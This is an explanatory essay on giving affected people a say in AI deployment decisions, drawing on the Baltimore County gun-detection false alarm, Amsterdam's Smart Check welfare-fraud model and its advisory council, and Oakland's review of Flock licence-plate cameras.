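# Giving affected people a say in whether an AI system is deployed

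## What it means to have a say in a deployment

Participation in AI deployment means involving affected people in deployment decisions, which are an organisation's decisions to start, extend, limit or stop using an AI system in a particular setting. The organisation is called the deployer, e.g. a school district, landlord, employer or hospital, as distinct from the company that built the system. Affected people are those whom the system monitors, acts on or makes decisions about. They need not be users. For example, a welfare applicant may never touch the software that gives them a risk score. The idea of sharing such decisions is older than AI. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces one line of it to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where trade unions and researchers developed ways for employees to influence the computer systems introduced in their workplaces. American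 city planners had been arguing about resident participation since the 1960s.

### Where affected people could come in

Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland uses software from Omnilert to search camera images for guns. The school board approved the contract in August 2023, and Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023) put its cost at $2.66 million and its end in May 2027. The software checks images from 7,000 school cameras, according to The Baltimore Banner. One evening in October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a Kenwood High School student who had a bag of Doritos, as possibly holding a gun. According to the district's timeline (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. The principal nevertheless reported it to the school's police officer at 7:17. That officer called the local precinct, the first patrol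 officer arrived at 7:23, and police drew their guns on a group of teenagers.

Students, parents and staff could in principle have a say over such a system at six points, with a different question at each. When the district frames the problem, it can still respond to school shootings with cameras, counsellors, locked doors or something else. At purchase, the choice narrows to a product, a price and contract terms. A pilot raises the question of what would count as failure, though it can also begin before any public discussion. *MCPS leaders face questions over AI weapons screening contract* (Ramirez, 2026) reports that the superintendent in Montgomery County, also in Maryland, quietly signed a contract to test AI weapons screening in high schools. At roll-out, somebody has to decide who receives alerts, who can cancel them and who calls the police, which is what went wrong that evening at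 Kenwood. Renewal comes when the contract runs out. Removal can come at any time, usually after an incident.

Before purchase, every option is still open, but nobody has seen the system at work in their own corridors. An incident provides plenty of evidence, but by then the deployer has spent the money and has a decision to defend. After an incident in Baltimore County, a councilman called for a review, the district announced retraining about a week later, and the state's inspector general for education investigated, The Baltimore Banner reported. In November 2026, current and former students sued the district, the police department and Omnilert, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* (2026). They were contesting a decision the board had made more than three years earlier, in August 2023. Their complaint alleges that officials had "no standards or protocols"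 against false alerts, as quoted in Griffith's *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (2026). TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reported that the district stood by the system.

### Forms of say and their legal force

The law largely determines what people can do at any of these points. A right to information only obliges the deployer to tell them about the system. A right to consultation lets them give an opinion before the decision, but the deployer may reject that opinion. The value of this right depends on what happens if the deployer skips the consultation. If consultation is a legal condition of the decision, a court may be able to delay the deployment until the consultation has taken place, but the deployer can still go ahead afterwards.

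Under a consent right, a decision to deploy is valid only if representatives of the affected people agree or an arbiter's ruling replaces their agreement. The arbiter prevents either side from holding out indefinitely, which gives both a reason to bargain over terms. A strict veto has no arbiter, so a refusal is final. An individual opt-out exempts one person from the system but leaves the deployment in place. This may suit a scoring tool with a human alternative, but it hardly suits a corridor camera, which films everyone who walks past. A person who opts out may also have to accept a slower service.

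### Arnstein's ladder and participation-washing

The best-known ranking of participation comes from urban policy. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sorts resident involvement in American federal programmes into eight rungs, according to how much power residents had over the result. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods, and her article is an insider's criticism of such programmes as well as a classification.

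The bottom rungs of Arnstein's ladder are manipulation, where officials put residents on rubber-stamp committees, and therapy, where they treat powerlessness as an illness to cure. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein called these tokenism, because residents may hear, speak and even sit on a board while officials keep the right to decide. Residents gain decision-making power only on the top three rungs: partnership, in which they negotiate shared decisions with officials; delegated power, in which they hold most of the seats or a veto; and citizen control, in which they run the programme.

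Two cities illustrate how far apart the rungs of Arnstein's ladder are. In New Haven, officials asked people at a meeting to raise their hands for or against a health clinic and presented this as participation in planning. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's grant application and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff, and a rule that no plan could go to the city council until they had reviewed it and both sides had settled their differences. Arnstein called this a veto power, but under federal law the council still made the final decision. About fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and all but one of those did so because angry residents forced them to.

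Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder simplifies. It treats residents and officials as two uniform blocs, which they never are. It also omits obstacles such as racism and paternalism among officials, or the difficulty a poor community has in organising a representative and accountable group. She thought real programmes might need 150 rungs. Timing also matters for AI deployments, since affected people may have less say in a partnership that begins after the system is bought than in a consultation held before.

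It is also not possible to predict the result of a process from its rung on the ladder. In Denver, consultation changed a plan, although it ranks well below partnership. Planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shops gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a salary cheque. Planners and residents then agreed to drop the education programme and set up credit institutions.

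Elmqvist and colleagues cite research that applied the ladder to recent participatory AI projects and found that most of them inform or consult. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned of "participation-washing", which means using participation to make a project appear to have consent, or to extract ideas and labour from people who get little in return. They distinguish participation as work (people label images or correct a system's errors, often unpaid and unaware), as consultation (short, occasional workshops) and as justice (long partnerships built on mutual benefit). Consultation can become a performance when a city makes workshops part of its approval process, because experts can then hold the workshop and ignore what they hear. It also has less effect as a product spreads beyond the setting where the consultation took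 place. This problem is worse for general-purpose models, and Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, see a "participatory ceiling" on their development. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, add that people easily confuse participation with other activities, which makes it easier to co-opt.

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that this problem persists after decades of criticism because of how public agencies keep records. Agencies document participation in categories they have fixed in advance, such as attendance, coded feedback and compliance logs, and a demand not to deploy the system at all fits none of them. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap. From twenty-two documents on three American deployments, they derive four conditions for a partial escape: a binding power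 to refuse that exists before any particular consultation, an oversight body independent of the deployer, a burden of proof on the deployer, and yearly review. Three cases chosen for contrast illustrate this claim better than they prove it. Pandey and Saxena say it would be refuted by a co-design process that gave a community real control over a deployed public system without outside legal authority, and they found none. A process in Denver came close, but it involved no AI, and the residents gained a better plan but no lasting control.

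### Reasons for a say

The oldest argument is that people should share in decisions that affect them. Roman law had a version of it, and the political scientist Robert Dahl gave it a modern form, in which everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, recount that Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but began to doubt it almost immediately. If people's influence depends on how much decisions affect them, those who pay more tax might claim more influence, and Latin Americans might claim a vote in US elections.

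In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that nobody can list the affected people beforehand, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, and that depends on who takes part. His answer was to include everyone whose interests the decision might possibly affect, which ultimately gives everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on practically everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts this as the only coherent reading of the principle, but concludes that the principle then cannot serve its original purpose of limiting who gets a say.

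Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, argues that only people's essential interests in governing and developing their own lives should count, and that their claim to a say should grow with the effect on those interests. This answers an objection from Robert Nozick, in which several people hope to marry the same person and so all have a stake in that person's choice. Giving them a vote would destroy the self-determination that the principle protects. A rival principle would include only people whom a law or policy subjects to coercion. That makes it easier to say who is included, and it covers police surveillance well, but it seems to miss a private landlord's cameras. Warren criticizes it for ignoring effects that do not come from state commands.

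Goodin's difficulty is smaller for a single deployment, but it remains. The cameras at Kenwood film a fairly definite set of people. Goodin's later essay, which Fung and Gray (2024) printed in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, offers four measures of how much people's dealings with one another matter: their frequency, range, depth and certainty. A student who passes the cameras every day would rank above a parent who visits twice a year. But a student whom a correct alert might save is also affected, and so are the students who will enrol in 2030. We can use the principle to identify roughly who should have a say, but not to predict what they will want.

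A more modest reason to give affected people a say is their local knowledge, and Denver is a clear example. The Scandinavian tradition of participatory design involves mutual learning, in which designers find out how people actually work and those people find out what the technology could do. A more demanding reason is to protect people from domination, which here means exposure to a power they cannot check, even if its holder uses it well. On this view, a gun detector that never made a mistake would still put students under surveillance they could not refuse.

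Different reasons for giving people a say support different forms of it. A deployer that wants local knowledge can get it by consulting affected people. Protecting them against domination requires something the deployer cannot ignore, which means a consent right, a veto or an outside body that can stop the system. The affected-interests principle alone is compatible with nearly all forms of say; Fung and Gray count even a duty to review a decision's effects on people as a weak form of influence.

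### Worries about giving one

The people who take part may not resemble the people affected. A government staff study of Model Cities in 1968, which Arnstein summarises, found that participants came disproportionately from the upwardly mobile working class. Their agreement to a city's plans was weak evidence of what the unemployed, the young or the very poor thought.

A right to refuse can also favour the existing practice. Affected people may get a vote on the new system but not on the practice it would replace, which may be slow, arbitrary or biased and probably began without consulting anyone. An ethical review of a child-welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania, quoted by Pandey and Saxena, described "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". This argument is serious if the tool is accurate and predicts the right thing, but affected people may be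 disputing that.

Affected people also include those who would lose out if a useful system were never deployed. In Detroit, Councilmember James Tate defended police facial recognition by arguing that victims of crime want every available tool. The beneficiaries of a gun detector are hard to organise because nobody knows in advance which students a correct alert would save, whereas students whom the police wrongly stopped can be identified and have lawyers. This tilts participation against deployment. The vendor and the deployer, who are already organised and have money at stake, push the other way, so the net tilt will vary between settings.

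### Who speaks for the affected

Large groups need representatives, and how they are chosen largely determines what participation can achieve. Elections make representatives accountable, since voters can remove those who ignore them, but a large electorate can leave a community within it poorly represented. Arnstein describes a dispute over this between Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who held that city councils already represent the community, and Adam Walinsky, who pointed to Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people whose needs the city's elected bodies had neglected for years. A school board that answers to a whole county may likewise give little representation to the students monitored by its cameras.

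Appointing participants is fast and, if the deployer chooses well, brings in expertise. It also lets the deployer pick agreeable people. Arnstein's example of placation is a few "hand-picked" poor residents on a public board, who answer to no constituency and are easily outvoted. Selection by lot produces a group that roughly mirrors the population, if it is large enough and the people invited accept, and no interest group can fill it with supporters. However, its members have no mandate from anyone, and a small group that bears most of the harm may get one seat or none. Self-selection, as at an open hearing, brings in people with strong views and direct experience but leaves out those without the time. The time required can be substantial. In some Model Cities, active residents were attending three to five meetings a week.

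With any of these methods, representatives do better when they have their own resources. Arnstein thought partnership worked best when residents' leaders answered to an organised base, were paid for their time, and could hire and fire their own lawyers and technicians. All four methods depend on people being able to form and express a view about the system. Where someone lacks the mental capacity for a particular decision, the law may have another person make it in their best interests.

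### Outcomes and their causes

Six results cover most of what can happen to a deployment once affected people have had a say:

1. No change: the deployer does what it had planned.
2. Changed design: the system itself works differently, e.g. without a certain source of data.
3. Conditions on use: the system stays as it was, and rules limit who may use it, for what purpose or for how long.
4. Delay: use starts later than planned, or pauses.
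5. Withdrawal before use: the deployer gives up the plan.
6. Removal after use: the deployer switches off a working system.

The scale measures how much the decision changed, not whether the change was good. Removing a useful system can be a worse result than putting a sensible condition on it. A case can also involve more than one step, for instance when a delay leads to conditions.

A case's position on the scale does not explain how it got there. Suppose Baltimore County holds a student forum in the spring of 2027 and then lets the Omnilert contract lapse in May. The removal would have followed the forum, but also the false alarm, the inspector general's report, the lawsuit, and perhaps a budget cut or a cheaper offer from a competitor. Any of these might have been enough to cause it. A deployer may even credit consultation for a withdrawal it had already decided on to save money, because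 that sounds better.

The evidence that an objection changed a deployer's plan is stronger when records show that the deployer meant to go ahead, when the objection was specific and the change addresses it, and when other explanations don't hold up. The Denver case meets this standard fairly well. The programme's technical director described what the planners had assumed beforehand, and the new plan addressed the residents' point about credit. The evidence is stronger still if a comparable deployer faced the same costs and publicity, consulted nobody, and went ahead.

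A right to refuse can influence which systems are deployed even if nobody uses it. An employer that needs the agreement of an elected employees' body may never propose a system it expects that body to reject. Because an unproposed system leaves no case to study, a lack of observed changes doesn't show that the employees had no influence.

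## Amsterdam's welfare recipients and a fraud-risk model

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a machine-learning model, to pick out welfare applications for investigation. In March 2022 a council of welfare recipients and their advocates advised the city to stop the project, and in November 2023 the city stopped it. The records are good enough to examine whether the council's advice caused that decision, because the city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on its own data. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

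### The model and its purpose

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to the city's investigators if something looks wrong. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and in some cases visit their home unannounced. Payments may be delayed during the investigation. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, provided figures showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, and said that in those cases the city has "wrongly harassed people".

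The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first decision. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those investigated. City staff projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. People who receive too much have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) described the aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. Officials also had a recent scandal in mind. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were falsely accused. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

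Smart Check used 15 variables, such as an applicant's assets, earlier applications for benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender and nationality, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each variable, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on to further checks. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

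The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city consulted, pointed out that a model trained this way can learn the caseworkers' old biases. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two more problems with the data. The city admitted that labeling past cases as "investigation-worthy" or not was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were also labeled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Training on such a high share may lead a model to flag too many people.

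### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, who were benefit recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. The municipality had founded it by ordinance and entitled it to give early advice on policy, whether or not officials asked (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2015). This was a consultation right, so the city could reject the advice.

City staff first presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021, about two years into the design work. They explained what the model was for, which data it used and how they had tested it for bias, and then took questions. Members wanted to know whether it would benefit them. "We distrusted it from the start," recalled Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the late 1970s. Members were still unconvinced after two more meetings, and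 in March 2022 the Participation Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued".

A project page on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections. Members considered it discriminatory to treat year of birth, among other variables, as a sign of possible fraud. They thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities. They also objected more generally to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

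In response to the first objection, the developers reduced the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. They also took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly, which addressed part of the second objection. But they continued the project, and the Participation Council stopped taking part.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all gave their approval. But Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefit system. That may be true, but its members had given reasons that the city could check. Henk Kroon, who helps benefit recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, also worried that officials could hide behind the system, which would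 make their mistakes harder to correct.

### Working through the 3%

The Participation Council argued that using the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of welfare applications were fraudulent. At that rate, 1,600 applications, roughly the number that later went through the pilot, would include 48 fraudulent ones and 1,552 that were not. Because the model scores every application, it would process the data of about 32 people who had committed no fraud for each person who had.

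Suppose the model catches 80% of the fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 10% of the others. These rates are invented and fairly generous. The model would flag 38 fraudulent applications and 155 legitimate ones, so four out of five flagged applications would involve no fraud. For half of the flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag only about 2.5% of the legitimate applications. Any test for something rare has this problem, and so would a caseworker with the same error rates.

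However, Smart Check looked for any application that deserved investigation, including those with honest mistakes, such as a forgotten savings account. These are not fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. Finding such a mistake before the first payment could save the applicant from a debt. If 10% of applications contained errors worth finding, the same imaginary model would flag 128 of them along with 144 sound applications, so nearly half of its flags would be right.

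It is unclear which rate is closer to the truth. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, and more than half of investigations found nothing, which suggests that the city confirmed a problem in less than 3.5% of cases. The Participation Council's 3% is close to that, so it may have included every irregularity the city found, rather than fraud alone. But caseworkers presumably missed some errors, so the true rate could be higher.

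Caseworkers already read every application, so the city could argue that the model exposed nobody to a new check. But the model added a score based on how other people's cases had turned out. Whether that is an acceptable way to treat someone who needs money for rent is a question of values, and better numbers would not have settled it.

### Who was wrongly flagged

To test the model for bias, the city first had to define fairness. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Other measures can give the opposite result. According to Lighthouse Reports' figures, the first model put the heavier burden on non-Dutch applicants, wrongly flagging 17.68% of them and 13.70% of Dutch applicants. But a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch (39.60%) than if the applicant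 was non-Dutch (33.33%). When groups differ in the share of their applications that deserve investigation, reducing one of these gaps tends to widen another.

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias in the same way, which deployers seldom do, and found that it went in the opposite direction from the model's.

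| Who decided | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| First model | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often, and non-Western nationals almost twice as often as Western ones | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Little difference | Still wrongly flagged men more often |
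| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

The team knew that the project would end if they could not correct the first model's bias. They reweighted the training data so that cases deserving investigation counted less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. This removed most of the gap between nationalities. The team did not try to correct the gap between men and women.

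Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate and researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences who had been informally advising the city on its AI systems, thought this approach could not work. He said he nearly fell out of his chair when he saw the plan in February 2023. In a letter to officials, he argued that reweighting might make the model fairer to migrants as a whole while it still discriminated against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that these biases would be hard to detect. Lighthouse Reports later found a related effect. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. De Zwart's deeper objection, which reweighting could not address, was that no government should use data on past behaviour to judge what a citizen will do.

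In the pilot, the bias reversed, and the reweighted model erred against Dutch applicants and women, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often. Lighthouse Reports could not easily explain why. Chance may have played some part, since the numbers were small. If, for example, the pilot wrongly flagged 80 people from equal numbers of male and female applicants, a gap of 22% would mean 44 women and 36 men, which could easily be luck. The project page describes the bias analysis as inconclusive, and de Koning said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The results did not prove discrimination, but the city could not show that it had the fair model it had promised.

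### Whether the pilot beat the caseworkers

The pilot ran for a few months in the spring and summer of 2023, though sources differ on the exact dates. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. According to the city's project page, the final evaluation found that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives. But the journalists report that the model flagged more people than the old process had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls it "no more effective" than the caseworkers.

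The two accounts cannot both be true of the same comparison. If a model flags more people and is right about as often, it must also wrongly flag more people. The disagreement most likely comes from the pilot's design. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model, but the register describes an employee who checked applications after the model had labelled them. Checking afterwards can catch a bad flag, but it doesn't show which applications a caseworker would have picked without the model.

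Any comparison therefore had to use caseworker results from another period, and the answer could depend on which results the evaluators chose and what they counted. One stated goal of the pilot was to reduce the proportion of false positives. In a hypothetical example where the old process flagged 112 people, 62 of them wrongly, and the model flagged 150, 75 of them wrongly, the proportion would fall from 55% to 50%, but 13 more people would face a needless check. An evaluator could call that an improvement when an applicant might not. The project page gives no such figures, so the claim that the model beat the caseworkers remains unsupported.

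The city had good reason to expect a better result, because the model had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests before the pilot. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold for flagging a case was too low, which would fit with training data in which half of the cases were suspicious. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the reversed bias was harder to fix, and it ended the project.

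### Why the project ended

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. In early November 2023, de Zwart advised the municipality and the city council to end it. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough need for it to justify that risk. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. Some months later, he said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". In April 2024 the city council agreed with his decision.

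On the outcome scale, the Participation Council's advice led to a changed design. The evidence for this is fairly good, because members objected specifically to year of birth and the developers then removed age. The city was already trying to avoid demographic variables and might have dropped age anyway, but according to both the project page and the journalists, the Council prompted the change.

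There is much less evidence that the advice stopped the project. The city had the Participation Council's objection from March 2022, but it went on to reweight the model, enter it in the public register and start using it on real applicants. It gave up within months of seeing the pilot results, and the alderman named bias as his reason. The city would probably have kept the model if the pilot had gone well, since the model's register entry already mentioned monitoring after a successful pilot.

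The advice may still have had some indirect effect. Groot Wassink said that some parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing, and a recorded objection from welfare recipients would have supported their criticism. But the childcare scandal had already made Dutch politicians nervous about biased algorithms, and de Zwart had given his own advice only weeks earlier. The project page does not separate these influences. It says that the city council's concerns "also reflected those of the Participatieraad" (the Participation Council). The two bodies did share concerns, but that does not show that one influenced the other. The page also treats a demand to end the project largely as useful feedback on variables, much like the official records that Pandey and Saxena criticise.

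The elected city council had hardly more influence before the pilot. Its members learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The city later estimated it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether that money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person.

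### Back to the caseworkers

When the city dropped the model, it returned to caseworkers who, according to the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept. He said many of de Zwart's criticisms applied equally to the human process, and that going back to it was also a decision. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

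This is a strong objection. The pilot did not show that the model was more biased than the caseworkers, because the city did not run the two side by side. If the city had followed the Participation Council's advice in March 2022, it might never have measured its caseworkers' bias.

Van der Vliet replied that the Participation Council had never defended the old process. When asked whether that process discriminated, she said yes, "But we have always said that". She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with other problems, such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in a recipient's circumstances, and officials' distrust of the people they were supposed to help. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that would look for people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply for it.

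The reply shows that the Participation Council was consistent, but it doesn't help the people whom caseworkers wrongly flag. For them, it matters whether the city works as hard to correct its staff as it did to correct the model. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but, as of the journalists' 2025 account, had postponed it several times. The wider Dutch debate has moved toward de Zwart's position. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

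### The end of the Participation Council

Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council soon after Smart Check ended. The city's executive proposed this on 12 December 2023, about two weeks after Groot Wassink's announcement, and the city council approved it in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) cited an evaluation that found the participation system was not working properly. This explanation does not mention Smart Check, and the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection. For the next year, the city had no standing body of this kind. On important decisions, it promised to consult organisations that represented welfare recipients, but no ordinance set out how.

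The replacement body dates from January 2025 and, like its predecessor, cannot block anything. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), it is an advisory council of six to twelve members that can give advice whether or not it is asked. The council has six weeks to respond to a request and can extend this once, by up to four weeks. The executive must expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time, but may ignore advice that arrives late.

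City staff give the advisory council more help, including drafting its advice as the members wish. This saves the volunteers work, but it also means that city employees write up the criticism of the city's plans. The executive appoints the members and the chair, and it chose the first group alone. Later vacancies go through a selection committee on which the executive and the council have equal numbers of seats. Arnstein's worry about hand-picked boards applies here, even if the executive chooses in good faith.

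Former members of the Participation Council may not join. The official explanation is that other people should get a turn, a common reason for term limits, but the rule also excludes van der Vliet and everyone else who had dealt with Smart Check. In October 2025 the city opened membership to people who are neither welfare recipients nor their representatives but who, in the executive's judgement, have relevant experience, expertise or ties to recipients. The city aims to keep at least six seats for recipients and their organisations, which would be half of a full council of twelve (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

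## Oakland and Detroit residents and police surveillance

Oakland, California, gives residents a more formal role in surveillance decisions than Amsterdam gave its welfare recipients. City departments may not use a new surveillance technology until a volunteer commission has reviewed it and the elected city council has approved a policy for it. In October 2025 the commission voted against a larger network of police cameras, most of which read licence plates. The council approved the network anyway in December, with conditions, but the city had not signed the contract by the following August.

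### How Oakland's ordinance works

Oakland's surveillance ordinance is one of several American local laws known as community control over police surveillance. The council created the Privacy Advisory Commission first, in January 2016, according to the bylaws in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Agenda Packet for the Privacy Advisory Commission meeting* (2025). An ad hoc committee had already written policies for a surveillance centre and a thermal camera, and a report by the City of Oakland (2017) proposed making a similar process compulsory. It now has five steps:

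1. The department writes an impact report on the technology and a use policy, which sets out who may use it, for what purposes, and with whom they may share the data.
2. The commission reviews both documents in public and makes a recommendation.
3. The council decides whether the benefits outweigh the costs and whether civil liberties are safe. The department cannot start using the technology until the council adopts the policy.
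4. Every year, the department reports on use, data sharing, complaints, audits, breaches, results and costs.
5. The commission recommends that the city continue, stop or change the policy, and the council decides.

The ordinance covers licence-plate readers. Its definition of surveillance, in the *Supplemental Report* (2018), includes observing people who can be identified from plate data "when combined with any other record".

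Under this process, residents have a right to be consulted through the commission, and the council has the power to refuse. The yearly review is more unusual, because the council must consider whether to keep each technology even if no contract is ending and nothing has gone wrong. The ordinance makes an exception for "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies. Pandey and Saxena note that organisers behind the ordinance immediately saw this exception as a way around it.

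The eight council members and the mayor each choose one of the commission's nine members. The commissioners' independence therefore depends a good deal on whom these officials pick, and in this case they picked people who were willing to disagree with them. Seven seats represent districts, which spreads membership across the city, but none is set aside for immigrants or other groups with particular reasons to fear police data. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025) for November listed two seats as vacant.

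### The vote on Flock

Flock Safety supplies Oakland's plate readers. The cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software reads the plates and compares them with lists of stolen or wanted cars. Before stopping a driver because of an alert, an officer must check that the plate, make, model and colour match. Police can also search the past 30 days of images, for instance to find cars that were near a robbery. Flock owns the cameras and runs the database. Agencies can let one another search their images, and this sharing worried opponents most.

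The network reached Oakland in 2024, when the California Highway Patrol, a state police force, ordered about 480 cameras for the city and nearby freeways, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom Announces Contract to Install 480 New High-Tech Cameras* (2024). The city council approved a policy for the police's license plate readers that July, after the commission reviewed it.

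The 2025 proposal would keep 290 plate readers, add 40 cameras that officers could turn and zoom, and connect privately owned security cameras to Flock's platform. It would cost $2,252,500 for two years, and the city would waive competitive bidding, according to the City of Oakland's *OPD Community Safety Cameras Policy And FLOCK Agreement*.

In October the commission voted 4–2 against the proposal because of privacy concerns, Local News Matters reported. Two commissioners then resigned and one of them sued, according to a news report quoted in Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*. The commissioner who sued was apparently Brian Hofer, a former chair whom the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2025) still listed as a member in September. Hofer's lawsuit alleged that the police had not followed their own rules for keeping Flock data from agencies outside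 California. On the same day, in the letter *Shut Down Flock Safety’s Mass Surveillance Network* (ACLU of Northern California, 2025), a coalition demanded that the council reject the whole proposal.

The next evening, 18 November, more than 100 people signed up to speak to the council's Public Safety Committee, and the vast majority opposed the contract. The committee split 2–2. Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025) reported that the proposal would therefore not go to the full council.

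The proposal reached the full council four weeks later. The Rules and Legislation Committee put it directly on the council's agenda, although many people had expected an amended version to return to the Public Safety Committee. On 16 December the council heard 145 speakers, this time on both sides, and approved the contract 7–1, with Carroll Fife opposed. Rowena Brown, who had voted no in committee, proposed amendments with Charlene Wang and then voted yes.

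Business owners and residents had demonstrated for the cameras outside city hall in October, so the worry that a system's beneficiaries are hard to organise did not apply here. Tuan Ngo, a Vietnamese immigrant, told the council that immigrant businesses needed protection from crime and that "no immigrants have been deported from Oakland because of Flock cameras". The affected people included those whom the cameras might expose to deportation and those whose shops had been robbed, and some residents presumably belonged to both groups.

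### The conditions and the unsigned contract

According to Local News Matters, the amendments added safeguards against sharing data outside California and called for five independent audits over the two years. *Oakland Council Approves Two-Year Flock Deal to Expand License-Plate Camera Network*, from the aggregator Particle.news, instead lists quarterly audits, which would total eight. It also lists an order to invite new bids within 18 months.

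City documents confirm some of the conditions. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for June includes the police's annual report on license plate readers, which links a revised police policy to council Resolution 91008. The policy forbids using the data for immigration enforcement or to pursue people over reproductive or gender-affirming care. The city's chief privacy officer and the police department's head of information technology must both approve any new data-sharing arrangement. In an emergency, the police can share data first but must inform the privacy officer within 72 hours after the emergency ends. The policy requires annual audits but does not require an independent auditor.

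The two-official rule gives someone outside the police department the power to refuse, though that person is still a city employee. The rule applies to new arrangements, but nearly 70 outside agencies already had access in 2025, which they got by agreeing to three statements on a form. In April 2026 the police were still sending those agencies a stricter agreement. The revised policy also widened the use of plate data, e.g. by letting the police share it with the public works department to catch illegal dumpers.

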